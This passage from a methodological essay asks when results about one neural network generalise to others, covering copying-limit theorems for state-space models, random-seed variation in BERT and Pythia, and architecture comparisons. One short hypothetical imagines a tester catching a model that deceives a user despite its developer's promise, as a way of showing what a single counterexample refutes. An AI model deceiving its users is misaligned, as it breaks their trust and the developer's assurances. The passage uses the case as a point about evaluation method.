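The formula also fails if the treatment changes z. Suppose the models in the target reason on 90% of prompts overall but on only 30% of simple questions about restaurants. Weighting by the 90% predicts a bias of 24%. The right weight is the rate of reasoning on the prompt used, here 30%, which predicts a bias of 48% if the two original rates still hold.

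Khosrowi's main objection concerns that proviso. Adjusting for how common a characteristic is in each population helps only if the characteristic has the same influence in both. Extra lessons might help pupils in one school but harm them in another, where classmates mock anyone who takes them. Counting the pupils who take extra lessons would not reveal this difference. Likewise, reasoning before answering might reduce a bias in one model family but, in another, give the model more room to justify the answer it already favoured. A researcher would have to measure the influence of reasoning in the target to find out, which brings back the circle.

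Pearl and Bareinboim accept that their method depends on knowing which mechanisms the populations share. They draw a diagram of the causes and mark every mechanism that might differ between the populations. If all of them might differ, the experiment contributes nothing, and the researcher has to learn about the target from scratch. She may have good grounds for leaving many mechanisms unmarked when comparing two Transformers from one developer, but she has few when comparing a Transformer with a network whose design is undisclosed.

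### What a single network can refute

A researcher can refute a claim of impossibility without knowing about shared causes. One clear case of a network doing something refutes the claim that no network trained in that way can do it. The network's architecture doesn't matter, because the claim covers every architecture.

Trott applies this argument to a long dispute about language. The linguist Noam Chomsky proposed that children hear too little language to learn its grammar unless they are born knowing some of it. A language model starts without built-in grammar, so if one learned grammar from about as much language as a child hears, that would be evidence against the claim that children hear too little. Biologists could not have run this test on rats, which have no known equivalent of human language.

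However, a counterexample has to fall within the scope of the claim. By Trott's figures, children hear about 10 million words in their first ten years, while GPT-3 learned from billions. GPT-3's success could refute the claim that no amount of text is enough, but not the claim that the amount a child hears is too little. Assistants whose post-training included people's ratings of their answers have learned from more than text, so their success does not refute the claim that text alone is not enough. A Transformer that recalls a detail from the start of a long document does not refute a claim that no state-space model of a certain size could do so.

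The success also has to be real. A network that guesses will get about half of all yes-or-no questions right, and one whose training data included the test may be repeating the answers. Controls matter as much here as in ordinary experiments, because the whole argument depends on one case.

A sound counterexample still supports only a narrow conclusion. Trott stresses that it shows a certain kind of input is sufficient for learning grammar, not necessary, so people may learn it in another way. The counterexample also doesn't show how common the ability is. Suppose a developer promises that no model trained by its method will ever deceive a user, and a tester catches one doing so. That one case breaks the promise, whatever the other models do. If the developer then says that such models are very rare, one case can't refute the claim, and the tester has to test a sample of models.

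Failures are harder to interpret, and a poor prompt is only one possible explanation. In *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) list three others: the task may be beyond all language models, it may be beyond this particular model, or post-training may be interfering. They warn against mistaking a bad prompt for a basic incapacity, and also against endlessly rewriting prompts for a model that will never succeed. The first mistake is easy to make, as one of their own examples shows. In April 2025 they suggested that counting the Rs in "strawberry" was beyond the leading models, because several had publicly failed at it. Newer language models count them correctly, so the failure was never evidence about language models in general. Only an argument from the models' design could have ruled out an exception, however many failures had been observed.

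## What mathematics proves about whole architectures

A theorem can cover networks that nobody has tested, or even trained, because its proof uses only their design. For example, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved in *Repeat After Me* that no model with a fixed-size memory can reliably repeat random strings beyond a certain length, whereas a small Transformer can.

The limit concerns a copying task, in which a model reads a random string, then a copy marker, and has to write the string out again. The limit applies to Mamba, older recurrent networks and any other model whose only record of the text is a fixed-size summary, called its *state*.

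### Counting states

Suppose the state has b bits and the string has L symbols, each drawn at random from an alphabet of V symbols. The proof has four steps:

1. A state of b bits has at most 2^b possible values, so the model is in one of at most 2^b states when it finishes reading.
2. From then on it receives nothing new except its own output. If it always writes the likeliest symbol, its state at this point fixes everything it will write.
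3. It can therefore give at most 2^b different answers.
4. Each answer is correct for only one string, so the model can copy at most 2^b of the V^L equally likely strings.

accuracy ≤ 2^b / V^L

With 1,000 bits and 32 symbols, each symbol takes 5 bits, so exact copying is possible only up to a length of 200. Accuracy is at most 1 in 32 at 201 symbols and at most 2^−50, or about one in a quadrillion, at 210. Choosing symbols partly at random doesn't help, because the bound holds for every outcome of the random choices.

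The paper states that the error is greater than 1 − |S|/D^L, where |S| is the number of possible states and D is the number of symbols, though the proof supports only "at least". The theorem sets no limit on the number of weights or on the computation per token, so the same bound applies to a larger network with the same number of possible states. Adding layers doesn't avoid the problem either. Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) proved in *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* that a stack of state-space layers is equivalent to one layer with all their states combined. Ten layers of 100 bits each therefore have the same limit as one layer of 1,000 bits.

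A Transformer avoids this limit because it keeps a record of every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues designed a two-layer Transformer that copies a string by finding where the last n symbols it wrote occur in the original, then writing the symbol that follows them. It can go wrong only if the same run of n symbols occurs twice, and in a random string of L symbols from an alphabet of V, the chance of that is below L²/V^n. For 210 symbols from an alphabet of 32, matching runs of five keeps the chance of error below 0.14%.

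A researcher who knows the size of a network's state can apply the copying limit without running the network, which avoids the extrapolator's circle. She can conclude that an untested state-space model will fail to copy random strings that are long enough, but not that an untested Transformer will succeed, because the proof for Transformers shows only that suitable weights exist.

### Trained models fail much earlier

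The states of real models are large. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose recurrent layers each have a state of about 8.8 million bits. That is enough to store more than 500,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, so the counting bound alone would rarely matter for an ordinary prompt.

Jelassi and colleagues therefore also trained Transformers and Mamba models, each with about 160 million weights, to copy strings. On random strings of up to 300 letters, the Transformers needed about a hundredth as many training examples as Mamba to learn the task. In another experiment, the researchers trained every model until it copied strings of up to 50 tokens perfectly, then tested it on strings of up to 1,000. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero on strings only slightly longer than those in training. The Transformers' accuracy declined more gradually, at a rate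 that depended on how they encoded token positions. A Transformer with the encoding used in the proof remained almost perfect at 1,000 tokens.

They also compared released Mamba models with Pythia, a family of Transformers trained on the same collection of text. The models had to find a person's number in a phone book included in the prompt. With at least 70 entries in the book, the smallest Pythia, with 410 million weights, did better than the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion, even though Mamba models were slightly better than Pythia models of the same size at predicting ordinary text. The smallest Pythia also beat the largest Mamba at copying ordinary passages. The large Mamba models had enough bits to store those passages, so the counting argument can't explain this failure, which is evidence about how these models learned to use their memory.

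The order of the prompt also mattered. In one task, the model had to find a short sequence in a text and write what followed it. Mamba did poorly on texts longer than those in training when the sequence came after the text, but handled them perfectly when it came first, because it could then search for the sequence and ignore the rest. Two experimenters could therefore reach opposite conclusions about Mamba's ability to look things up if one put the sequence before the text and the other put it after.

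### A proof that seems to contradict the limit

In *State Space Models are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection*, Nishikawa and Suzuki (2024) argue that state-space layers can do what attention does if they alternate with ordinary layers that process each token separately. To find the relevant tokens, attention compares a *query* from the current token with a *key* from each earlier one. A state-space layer has to summarise the earlier tokens before the query is available.

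Nishikawa and Suzuki approximate the strength of each match by a sum of products, where one factor depends only on the key and the other only on the query. The state-space layer adds up the key factors as it reads, and the next ordinary layer multiplies the sums by the query factors. The network can then pick out the right token if it matches clearly better than the others. They conclude that two such layers can copy random strings as accurately as desired, with a number of weights that grows much more slowly than the length of the string.

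This is compatible with the copying theorem because the two papers limit different things. Jelassi and colleagues limit the bits of state and allow any number of weights. Nishikawa and Suzuki limit the weights but allow numbers of unlimited precision and a layer whose window covers the whole input. A single number of unlimited precision could encode a book in its digits. On a real computer, their network would need enough memory to hold the string. They write that their construction avoids memory that grows in proportion to the string's length, but by the counting argument this can be true only of the weights.

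The result is also less practical than it sounds. Their bound on the network's size includes the 42nd power of the logarithm of the length, which for 1,000 tokens is about 10^35. Even this may be too low, because they state one lemma for a sum of N terms but their argument for it produces N^d, where d is the number of components in the query. The result also excludes models like Mamba, whose filtering of earlier text depends on the input.

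### Small changes in design

Merrill and colleagues explain that, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, a Transformer with a fixed number of layers can't keep track of five cups in a shell game for an unlimited number of swaps. The conjecture, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, is that circuits whose depth grows slowly with the length of the input can solve some problems that fixed-depth circuits can't. Unlike the counting bound, this result doesn't give a number of swaps at which a particular Transformer must fail.

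Although Mamba is recurrent and can update its record after every swap, it has the same limitation as a Transformer. A related design called Gated DeltaNet can avoid this limitation if one term in its update is doubled, which lets it swap two stored values. The original version can at most replace both values with their average, which loses track of which was which. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) cites a proof that without this kind of change, such networks can't even tell whether the number of ones is odd in sequences of arbitrary length.

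In the table, "possible" means that suitable weights exist.

| Design | Retrieving any item from a text of any length | Tracking any number of swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Possible | Impossible, if the conjecture is true |
| Mamba | Impossible | Impossible, if the conjecture is true |
| Gated DeltaNet with the doubled term | Impossible | Possible |
| Hybrid of attention and that Gated DeltaNet | Possible | Possible |

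Merrill and colleagues also proved that the hybrid can solve a problem that neither of its components can solve alone. The model reads a list of bits, five pointers to positions in the list, and a series of swaps between the pointers. It must then output the bit that the first pointer ends up pointing to. When they trained small models on this task, the hybrid stayed almost perfect at every difficulty tested, while the Transformer and the purely recurrent network got worse as the difficulty increased. Without the doubled term, the hybrid's accuracy fell to 57% at 128 swaps, where guessing would give 50%. The released hybrid families Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear don't use the doubled term, so the proof doesn't cover them.

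The copying limit applies to a hybrid if all its attention layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, because its total memory is then fixed and the counting argument holds. If any attention layer can attend to the whole text, the model's memory is not fixed and the argument does not apply.

The order of the layers can matter too. Cooper and colleagues trained small models on a task in which a number in the text specified how far back to look for the answer. Hybrids with the state-space layer first reached perfect accuracy with about 2,000 weights, while pure designs reached only about 90% with six times as many. Hybrids with the attention layer first did no better than the pure designs. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) proves that every ordering of state-space and windowed-attention layers is superior on some task. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in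 Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that hybrids also have limits on tasks that apply a series of functions in order. To apply a theorem to a target network, a researcher therefore needs to know much more than whether it is a hybrid or a state-space model.

### Writing out intermediate steps

The limit on tracking swaps applies to Transformers that answer without writing intermediate steps. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a Transformer that can write as many steps as it needs can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. In the shell game, it could write down the positions of the cups after each swap and work only from the latest line. The limit therefore doesn't apply to an assistant that writes out enough reasoning before answering.

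Intermediate steps don't remove the copying limit. What a fixed-state model writes after reading the string depends only on its state at that point, so the model can't recover information the state has lost. Tools can help, depending on what they store. Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, proved that a tool with a finite memory adds little more to the model's state than the bits it stores. But if the tool is an unlimited tape that starts with the input on it, even a small recurrent model can simulate any Turing machine, so it can copy a string of any length by rereading the tape. The copying limit therefore doesn't apply to an assistant that can reopen a file, even if its network is a Mamba.

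### What a design can express and what training produces

These theorems are about what a design can *express*, meaning what it could compute with some setting of its weights. Training may not produce a setting that does the task, even if one exists. For example, Mamba failed to copy passages that its state had room for. A Transformer can store a fact in both directions, but often can't reverse one that it learned in only one direction.

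A design that can express more may still do worse on an ordinary test. Merrill and colleagues chose the pointer problem because it resembles working out what a piece of code does. They then trained Olmo Hybrid, with 7 billion weights, to be closely comparable to a Transformer called Olmo 3. After initial training, the hybrid scored lower than Olmo 3 on coding tests (17.1 against 19.6) but higher on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. After a further stage of training, it was slightly ahead on code (32.9 against 32.1). No one could have predicted either result from the theorem about pointers, because these tests require much more than tracking swaps and looking up bits.

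Researchers can still use theorems to decide what to test. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) uses them to predict that attention will help most when the next token repeats something earlier in the text, and that recurrent layers will help when that token depends on a series of changes. Researchers have to measure whether trained models follow this pattern.

A theorem can prove much less about the restaurant preference. Two short descriptions take up far less memory than a state of practical size provides, so the copying limit doesn't affect them. Both a Transformer and a state-space model could have weights that favour the first restaurant, the second or neither, so a researcher has to look at what training does to find out which outcome is likely in a given network.

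## Networks that differ only in their random seed

The random seed is about the smallest thing a researcher can change between two networks of the same design trained on the same data. If changing it changes a behaviour, a result about that behaviour from one network doesn't hold even for other networks with the same architecture, let alone for those with a different one. Researchers have made this comparison many times and found that the seed's effect depends on the behaviour.

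### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned (further trained) 100 copies of BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started with the same BERT weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small added layer that gives the answer.

On new examples of the same kind as those in training, the 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the examples. All 100 were right about 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong about another 526.

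The researchers then used sentences designed to expose the shortcut of assuming that one sentence follows from another if it reuses the same words. For example, "The lawyer visited the doctor" has the same words as "The doctor visited the lawyer" but doesn't follow from it. On swapped sentences like these, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% and averaged 19%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the first sentence contained an extra phrase, as in "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%. Depending on the seed, someone who had fine-tuned BERT only once might have reported that it can't tell who did what to whom, or that it often can.

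The copies did behave alike on some unfamiliar sentences, however. "The senators were helped by the managers" doesn't imply that the senators helped the managers, but none of the 100 copies scored above 4% on passive sentences of this type, so testing any one of them would have revealed the failure.

### Stable averages, changing answers

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) reports much less variation. Jordan trained one small image classifier 60,000 times to sort photographs into ten categories. On a test set of 10,000 photographs, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best network beat the worst by 1.4 points. To check whether the best networks were really better, Jordan split the photographs in half. The quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other,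 so they had mostly been lucky with particular photographs.

The size of this luck can be calculated. Suppose that a share ε of the networks gets a given photograph wrong, and that a network's errors on different photographs are independent. The variance of accuracy on n photographs is then

variance = (1/n²) Σ ε(1 − ε)

For Jordan's networks, summing over all the photographs gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, nearly all of the 0.149. The small difference implies that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar photographs would have a standard deviation between seeds of only about 0.033 points.

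This calculation works only because the networks give different answers for individual photographs. For instance, about 36% of them classified one photograph correctly, and 61% classified another correctly. Changing the seed changed many of the answers but hardly affected how many were right.

Language models show a similar pattern. In their PolyPythia models, with ten seeds per size, van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy on most tests was consistent between seeds. They also measured how often two seeds chose the same answer, using Cohen's kappa:

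κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. On a question with four options, where two models choosing at random would agree 25% of the time, this means the trained models chose the same option about 62.5% of the time. An experimenter could therefore learn a lot from one seed about the accuracy of this design, but not about its answer to a particular question.

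Accuracy was not always stable either. Two of the ten runs at the largest size, 410 million weights, ended up clearly worse than the rest after sudden jumps in their training error. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that three of eight language models trained with an ordinary recipe ended up worse than the other five. A researcher who trained only one seed might not realise that her network was one of these outliers.

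A wide spread between seeds can also come from a poor test. The PolyPythia models' scores varied a lot on tests of gender bias, but van der Wal and colleagues suspected that the tests were too small or badly written to measure bias reliably. Before attributing such differences to the seed, a researcher needs to know how much one network's score would change on another set of similar questions.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token probabilities from five seeds of each size of PolyPythia model. After training, the probabilities were very similar across seeds for common words and function words such as "the" and "of", but much less similar for nouns, verbs and adjectives. For rare words, they were less similar than before training, when every network gave all tokens nearly equal probability.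 The restaurant experiment depends on a choice between two names, which are usually rare words, so it would be worth repeating with several seeds.

### Rules that training cannot tell apart

Like the BERT results, Jordan's show larger differences on unfamiliar material. Among 1,000 networks trained on photographs, true accuracy had an estimated standard deviation of 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 points on sketches. Jordan also took the version of BERT that McCoy and colleagues had used, fine-tuned it on a different task, and estimated a standard deviation of only 0.21 points on familiar examples. The figure for a larger version of BERT was 2.08 points, because some of its fine-tuning runs went badly. Since McCoy and colleagues used the smaller version, the wide range on swapped sentences probably doesn't come from unstable training of this kind.

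A more likely explanation is that training adjusts a network only according to its answers on the training examples. If two rules give the same answers on all of these examples, the examples don't favour either rule, and the seed can determine which one the network learns. McCoy and colleagues similarly suggest that many different settings of the weights fit the training data equally well.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues, in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), trained small Transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The two known rules for this task are to move the auxiliary verb of the main clause, which is correct English, or to move whichever auxiliary comes first. Both rules fitted every question in the training data, but they gave different results on the test sentences. In one set of 80 six-layer networks, most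 learned the correct rule and scored 100%, while some learned the other and scored 0%.

The average score of these 80 networks would describe hardly any of them. The standard error formulas used earlier for samples of models would still give the uncertainty of the average, but estimating how often each rule appears would be more useful for predicting the next network's behaviour. The scores of networks with three layers instead clustered around 70%, apparently because these networks were too small to apply either rule consistently.

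The same researchers found two groups among copies of a larger model, a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights. They replaced the weights in its final layers with random ones and trained it further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions, repeating this 80 times. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group scored close to 0% because they never learned to answer in the required format. The other group scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The models' overall training error did not fall into two groups, so someone tracking only that error, as is usual, could not have detected the split.

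When questions made up more than 20% of the mixture, all 80 models did about as well as guessing or better. All 80 copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights did too, even when questions made up only 10%. More examples or a larger network made the outcome depend less on the seed.

The restaurant preference could differ between seeds in the same way. Suppose reviewers usually name their favourite restaurant first and describe it at greater length. A network could learn to favour the restaurant named first or the one with the longer description, and either rule would help it predict the reviews. Networks that learned different rules would agree whenever the first restaurant had the longer description. An experimenter could tell these networks apart by giving the second restaurant the longer description.

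Ambiguous training data makes such differences possible but doesn't guarantee them. All 100 copies of BERT misread passive sentences, although, as far as anyone knows, nothing in their fine-tuning forced them to. Some rules may be easier for a given design to learn, or the network's earlier training may already favour them.

### Judging liquids

van Assen, Nishida and Fleming (2020), in *Visual perception of liquids*, trained 100 networks that behaved alike in a way their training did not directly reward. The networks watched short computer-generated films of liquids and estimated how thick each liquid was on a 16-step scale. They learned from the true thickness in the simulation, but the researchers compared their estimates with the average ratings of 16 people, who often made mistakes. The networks' error relative to these ratings averaged 1.70 steps, with a standard deviation of only 0.10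 between seeds. A typical person differed from the group average by 1.99 steps.

Two features of the study may have helped the networks to converge. The researchers chose the training settings partly because they produced networks that resembled people, and nine of the ten types of scene in the test had also appeared in training. The researchers used the network closest to the human ratings for most of the detailed analysis. Its error of 1.50 was two standard deviations better than average, so it was not typical even of this consistent group.

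### Differences inside the network

Networks that behave alike may still work differently inside. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten instances of each of several image networks, changing only the starting weights. Instances of one design all scored between 84.4% and 85.9%. The researchers compared their representations, meaning the patterns of internal activity with which they responded to images, in four steps:

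1. They showed a network 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten categories, and recorded the activity in one layer.
2. For every pair of images, they calculated how different the two patterns of activity were. This gave 499,500 distances.
3. They did the same for a second network and calculated the correlation, r, between the two lists of distances.
4. They squared the correlation to get the *representational consistency*, r².

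The result is 100% if both networks treat the same pairs of images as similar and the same pairs as different. The method compares distances between images, so it doesn't require matching the units of one network to those of the other.

In the last layer of one design, consistency fell to 44%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66. Consistency was 88% when the researchers averaged the activity for each category before comparing the ten averages. The relations between categories were therefore fairly similar across networks, but the relations between individual images within a category were much less so. Training had rewarded the networks for separating the categories and had hardly constrained the arrangement of images inside each one. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes a comparable result for four seeds of a language model, which developed the same large-scale internal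 structure but differed in detail.

The 44% figure depends on the design and the distance measure. The lowest values in two other designs were 71% and 62%. In the first design, using ordinary straight-line distance instead of a correlation-based one raised the figure to 74%. Van Assen and colleagues reported a similarity of 0.90 for the last layer of their liquid networks, but they used another measure, so this doesn't show that their networks were more alike than the others.

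Low consistency between networks' internal representations does not show that the networks behave differently. In a separate experiment, van Assen and colleagues cut the last hidden layer of a network from 4,096 units to 15 and retrained it. Its predictions remained practically as accurate, although its internal representation changed a great deal.

Hidden differences can still affect how the networks behave after further training. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small Transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The networks' final training errors were all within 5% of each other. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network to calculate the angle between two lines, each connecting two cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas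 or all elsewhere, while the test combined cities from both groups.

On new questions like those in fine-tuning, the median network was right 89% of the time. On the mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 of the 278 networks reached 30%. Picking the 27 networks with the lowest initial training error would not have helped, since only two of them were among those 15.

To find the cause, Yang and Park trained two poor networks to reproduce the internal activity of a good one. After fine-tuning, the poor networks' accuracy on mixed questions rose to 28% and 27%. Training them to reproduce the good network's outputs didn't improve their accuracy. The representations formed in initial training therefore influenced what the networks could learn later, even though tests of their existing behaviour hadn't revealed the difference.

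Two text predictors that seemed interchangeable might therefore behave differently once post-training turns them into assistants. Evidence from real language models is still limited. Yang and Park fine-tuned ten seeds of a Pythia model on facts about invented people, then tested them on questions that combined two facts. Accuracy across seeds ranged from 21% to 32% at 160 million weights and from 30% to 54% at 410 million.

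In the experiments with cities, the seed used for initial training also mattered much more than the one used for fine-tuning, except for networks on the borderline between success and failure. This supports a conjecture by McCoy and colleagues that their copies of BERT would have varied even more if each had been trained separately from the start. Assistants built on the same downloaded weights may therefore agree partly because those weights came from a single initial training seed.

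### Larger models

The predictions of models that differ only in their random seed become more alike as the models get larger, but slowly. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured how far individual models' predictions were from their pooled prediction. They found that this disagreement is roughly proportional to N^−γ, where N is the number of weights. For released families whose members differ only in seed, γ was between about 0.14 and 0.20. Using models with ten times as many weights would therefore reduce disagreement by 27% to 37%. If the trend continued, models a thousand times larger would still have a quarter to two-fifths of the original disagreement.

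Disagreement was greater on specialised material such as chess games, chemical notation and computer-checked proofs, and it shrank more slowly for tokens that were hard to predict. In the researchers' own small models, training data beyond a moderate amount made little difference. Models that shared the first part of their training disagreed less, and the longer that part was, the less they disagreed.

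Experiments with models of a billion weights or more usually involve only a few seeds. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes eight training runs of models with 1.3 billion weights. Scores on many standard tests varied greatly between runs, even when the data came in the same order, but the models' ability to predict ordinary text was fairly stable.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports results from three seeds of a model with 3 billion weights, with and without a stage of training on artificial sequences of symbols before ordinary text. The extra stage raised the average test score by 1.7 to 1.9 points across the three seeds. Its effect on a grammar test, however, ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so an experimenter with one seed might have concluded that the stage harmed grammar or that it helped, depending on the seed.

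The largest model in this group of studies has 35 billion weights. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three fine-tuning runs that taught it to reason in Greek. The standard deviation between seeds was 4.4 percentage points, more than the effect of any change to the data or training method that the researchers tried. With only three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points. No comparable public evidence exists for the largest commercial models.

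### How many seeds are enough

A few seeds may be enough to establish the direction of an effect. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a point in training at which a language model does worse than chance on sentences with a repeated name. The error appeared in all nine versions of a 160-million-weight Pythia model, which differed in seed, data order or starting weights. Accuracy ranged from 14.7% to 36.3%, so a single version would have shown that the error exists but given only a rough idea of its size.

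*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds on 34 grammatical patterns under 96 training conditions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the best and worst seed was typically 0.02, but in a tenth of the cases it exceeded 0.16. The scale compresses differences near and below chance, so it would have hidden much of the variation that McCoy and colleagues found on swapped sentences.

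A researcher who trains only three networks can also miss a less common outcome. If one network in five learns a different rule, all three will learn the common rule about half the time, and she would need 14 networks for a 95% chance of seeing both rules. The risk is just as great when she compares two architectures using one network of each. On BERT's swapped sentences, a gap of 40 points between two networks could come entirely from their seeds.

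## Training experiments that separate architecture, data and objective

Released models rarely differ only in architecture. To isolate its effect, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen trained their own networks for *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025).

### Three architectures reading the same text

One experiment compared a Transformer of the Pythia design, the state-space model Mamba, and RWKV, a modern recurrent network. Each had between 130 and 169 million weights. All three used the same tokenizer and read the same passages of web text in the same order. Six seeds per architecture gave 18 networks, each trained for 4,000 steps on about 2 billion tokens.

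The researchers gave every network the openings of about 78,000 sentences and recorded the log probability it assigned to the word that came next. From step 80 onwards, the correlation between any two networks at the same step was at least 0.93, whether or not they had the same architecture.

The networks also went through the same phases. Their predictions first reflected how common each word is overall, and then, increasingly, how often it follows the words before it. Michaelov and colleagues could explain up to 98% of the variance in the log-probabilities with three simple heuristics: the word's frequency, its frequency after the preceding four words, and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. Older Transformers with between 14 million and 12 billion weights went through the same phases, and the researchers suggest that the task of predicting the next word may be the main cause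 of these phases. But every network in the study had that task, so the experiment could not show what a different objective would have done.

The results are good evidence that the three architectures learn the same broad statistics of English. They are much weaker evidence about any particular behaviour. The 98% figure comes from early in training, when the networks depended most on word frequency and the heuristics explained between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model. As the networks improved, the share explained by the heuristics fell sharply, though it remained at least half.

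A correlation of 0.93 also means that a straight-line rule can't predict about 14% of the variance in one network's log-probabilities from the other's, since the square of 0.93 is about 0.86. Suppose two networks agreed exactly on 93% of the words, while their values for the other 7%, about 5,500 words, were unrelated but had the same average and spread. The correlation would still be 0.93. A behaviour that appears only in unusual situations could therefore easily differ between architectures without lowering the correlation much.

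The choice of test words probably raised the agreement. Each word had to be a single token for every model in the study, which favours common words, and Fehlauer and colleagues had found that even networks trained from different seeds agree most on those. The researchers also excluded sentences with a capital letter anywhere but at the start, so almost no names appeared. Each context was part of one sentence, so no network had to recall anything from an earlier sentence. The test therefore provides little evidence of how a network would choose between two named restaurants.

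Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge that size is another limitation. The only large, fully trained models were Transformers. The Mamba and RWKV networks were small and were trained on about 2 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for the older Pythia models.

### Why small experiments can miss a difference

Two parts of *Physics of Language Models*, a series by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, give a different impression of how much architecture matters. Part 4.1 compares Transformers with several fixed-state models, which, like Mamba, keep a summary of constant size. All the models had 1.3 billion weights and were trained on 100 billion tokens, a typical scale for university research. Changing only the random seed moved scores by up to 4 percentage points on one standard language test and up to 9 points on a test of finding information in documents. Most differences between the architectures were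 too small to distinguish from this variation.

Suppose one architecture is truly 1 point better than another, and the standard deviation between seeds is 1.5 points. If a researcher trains one network of each, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points, so the worse architecture will score higher about a third of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, the researcher would need about 35 networks of each architecture, which few laboratories can afford for models of this size.

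Repeating the runs doesn't help to compare architectures if the test is too hard for all of them. One of Allen-Zhu's questions gave the birth years of three people, paired each of them with someone else of the same age, and asked when one of these partners was born. Every model scored between 30% and 36%, and guessing would give 33%. These similar scores don't show that the architectures are equally good at combining two facts, because none of the networks had learned to do it.

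Allen-Zhu therefore also trained networks with fewer than 100 million weights on artificial tasks, each designed to require one skill. In one task, the network reads a shuffled list of links, each pairing an item with the one that follows it, and has to name the item a certain number of steps after a given one, without writing anything before the answer. Transformers managed 8 steps in one version and 16 in another, while the fixed-state models managed about 4 in both. In another task, which involved memorising invented biographies, the fixed-state models stored about 40% more information per weight than the transformers.

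*Physics of Language Models* attributes the difference in the number of steps to small errors in storing and retrieving each link, which add up over several steps. For example, a network that followed each link correctly 90% of the time would complete 16 links only 19% of the time. A lack of memory did not cause the difference, since one version of the task required less than 1,700 bits and the Mamba-2 network had a state of about 1.2 million 32-bit numbers.

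Artificial tasks show how readily an architecture learns a skill given plenty of practice, but not how much of that skill it will pick up from ordinary text. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* tests this with 64 larger training runs, training models of 1.3 to 8 billion weights on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. Each run at the largest size cost roughly $100,000. Models of the same size trained on the same text in the same order, and each architecture trained at its two or three best learning rates (how far training adjusts the weights at each step).

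Some differences that were invisible in the smaller runs appeared in the larger ones. One was the benefit of *Canon layers*, which combine each token's internal activity directly with that of the three tokens before it. Adding them to a Transformer, along with a small change to its position encoding, raised the average score on 13 standard tests by 0.8 to 1.5 points. In every setting, the worst Transformer with these changes beat the best one without them. In the smaller runs, which used 100 billion tokens, the gain was generally smaller than the variation between random seeds. The larger runs used better text as well as more of it, so Allen-Zhu can't tell whether the quality or the quantity revealed the gain.

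On the same average, the fixed-state models with 8 billion weights scored 67.3 to 68.0 points before the addition of Canon layers, slightly above the ordinary Transformer's 66.9, but the average did not show a much larger difference. Allen-Zhu then gave the models five people's birth years, mixed with varying amounts of unrelated text, and asked for one of the years.

| Unrelated text | Transformers | Fixed-state models |
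|---|---|---|
| None, all sizes | 99.1–100% | 99.1–100% |
| 500 tokens, all sizes | 99.5–100% | 72.5–98.2% |
| 2,000 tokens, 8 billion weights | Over 97% | 68.2% at best |

The counting limit on copying can't explain this gap, because the states had far more room than five names and years require. The length of the training passages can't explain it either, since the smaller fixed-state models had trained on longer passages than the Transformers. Because of the cost, Allen-Zhu didn't repeat these runs with new seeds, so a gap of 1 point on the standard tests could be luck. Luck is very unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 30 points that appears in three fixed-state designs.

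A more popular retrieval test hides one odd sentence, such as a statement about a "magic number", in ordinary text. With 500 tokens of text, all 24 kinds of model scored at least 99.4%, apparently because the sentence stands out so much that even a fixed-state model keeps it. An experimenter who used only this test would have wrongly concluded that the architectures retrieve information equally well.

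These results are compatible with those of Michaelov and colleagues. Most words in an isolated sentence depend on the few words just before them, and all the architectures handle this well. Finding one of five birth years among hundreds of other words requires an ability that tests on isolated sentences don't measure. So whether a result carries over to a new architecture depends on what the behaviour requires, and a high overall correlation isn't enough to show that it will.

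### Finding the component responsible

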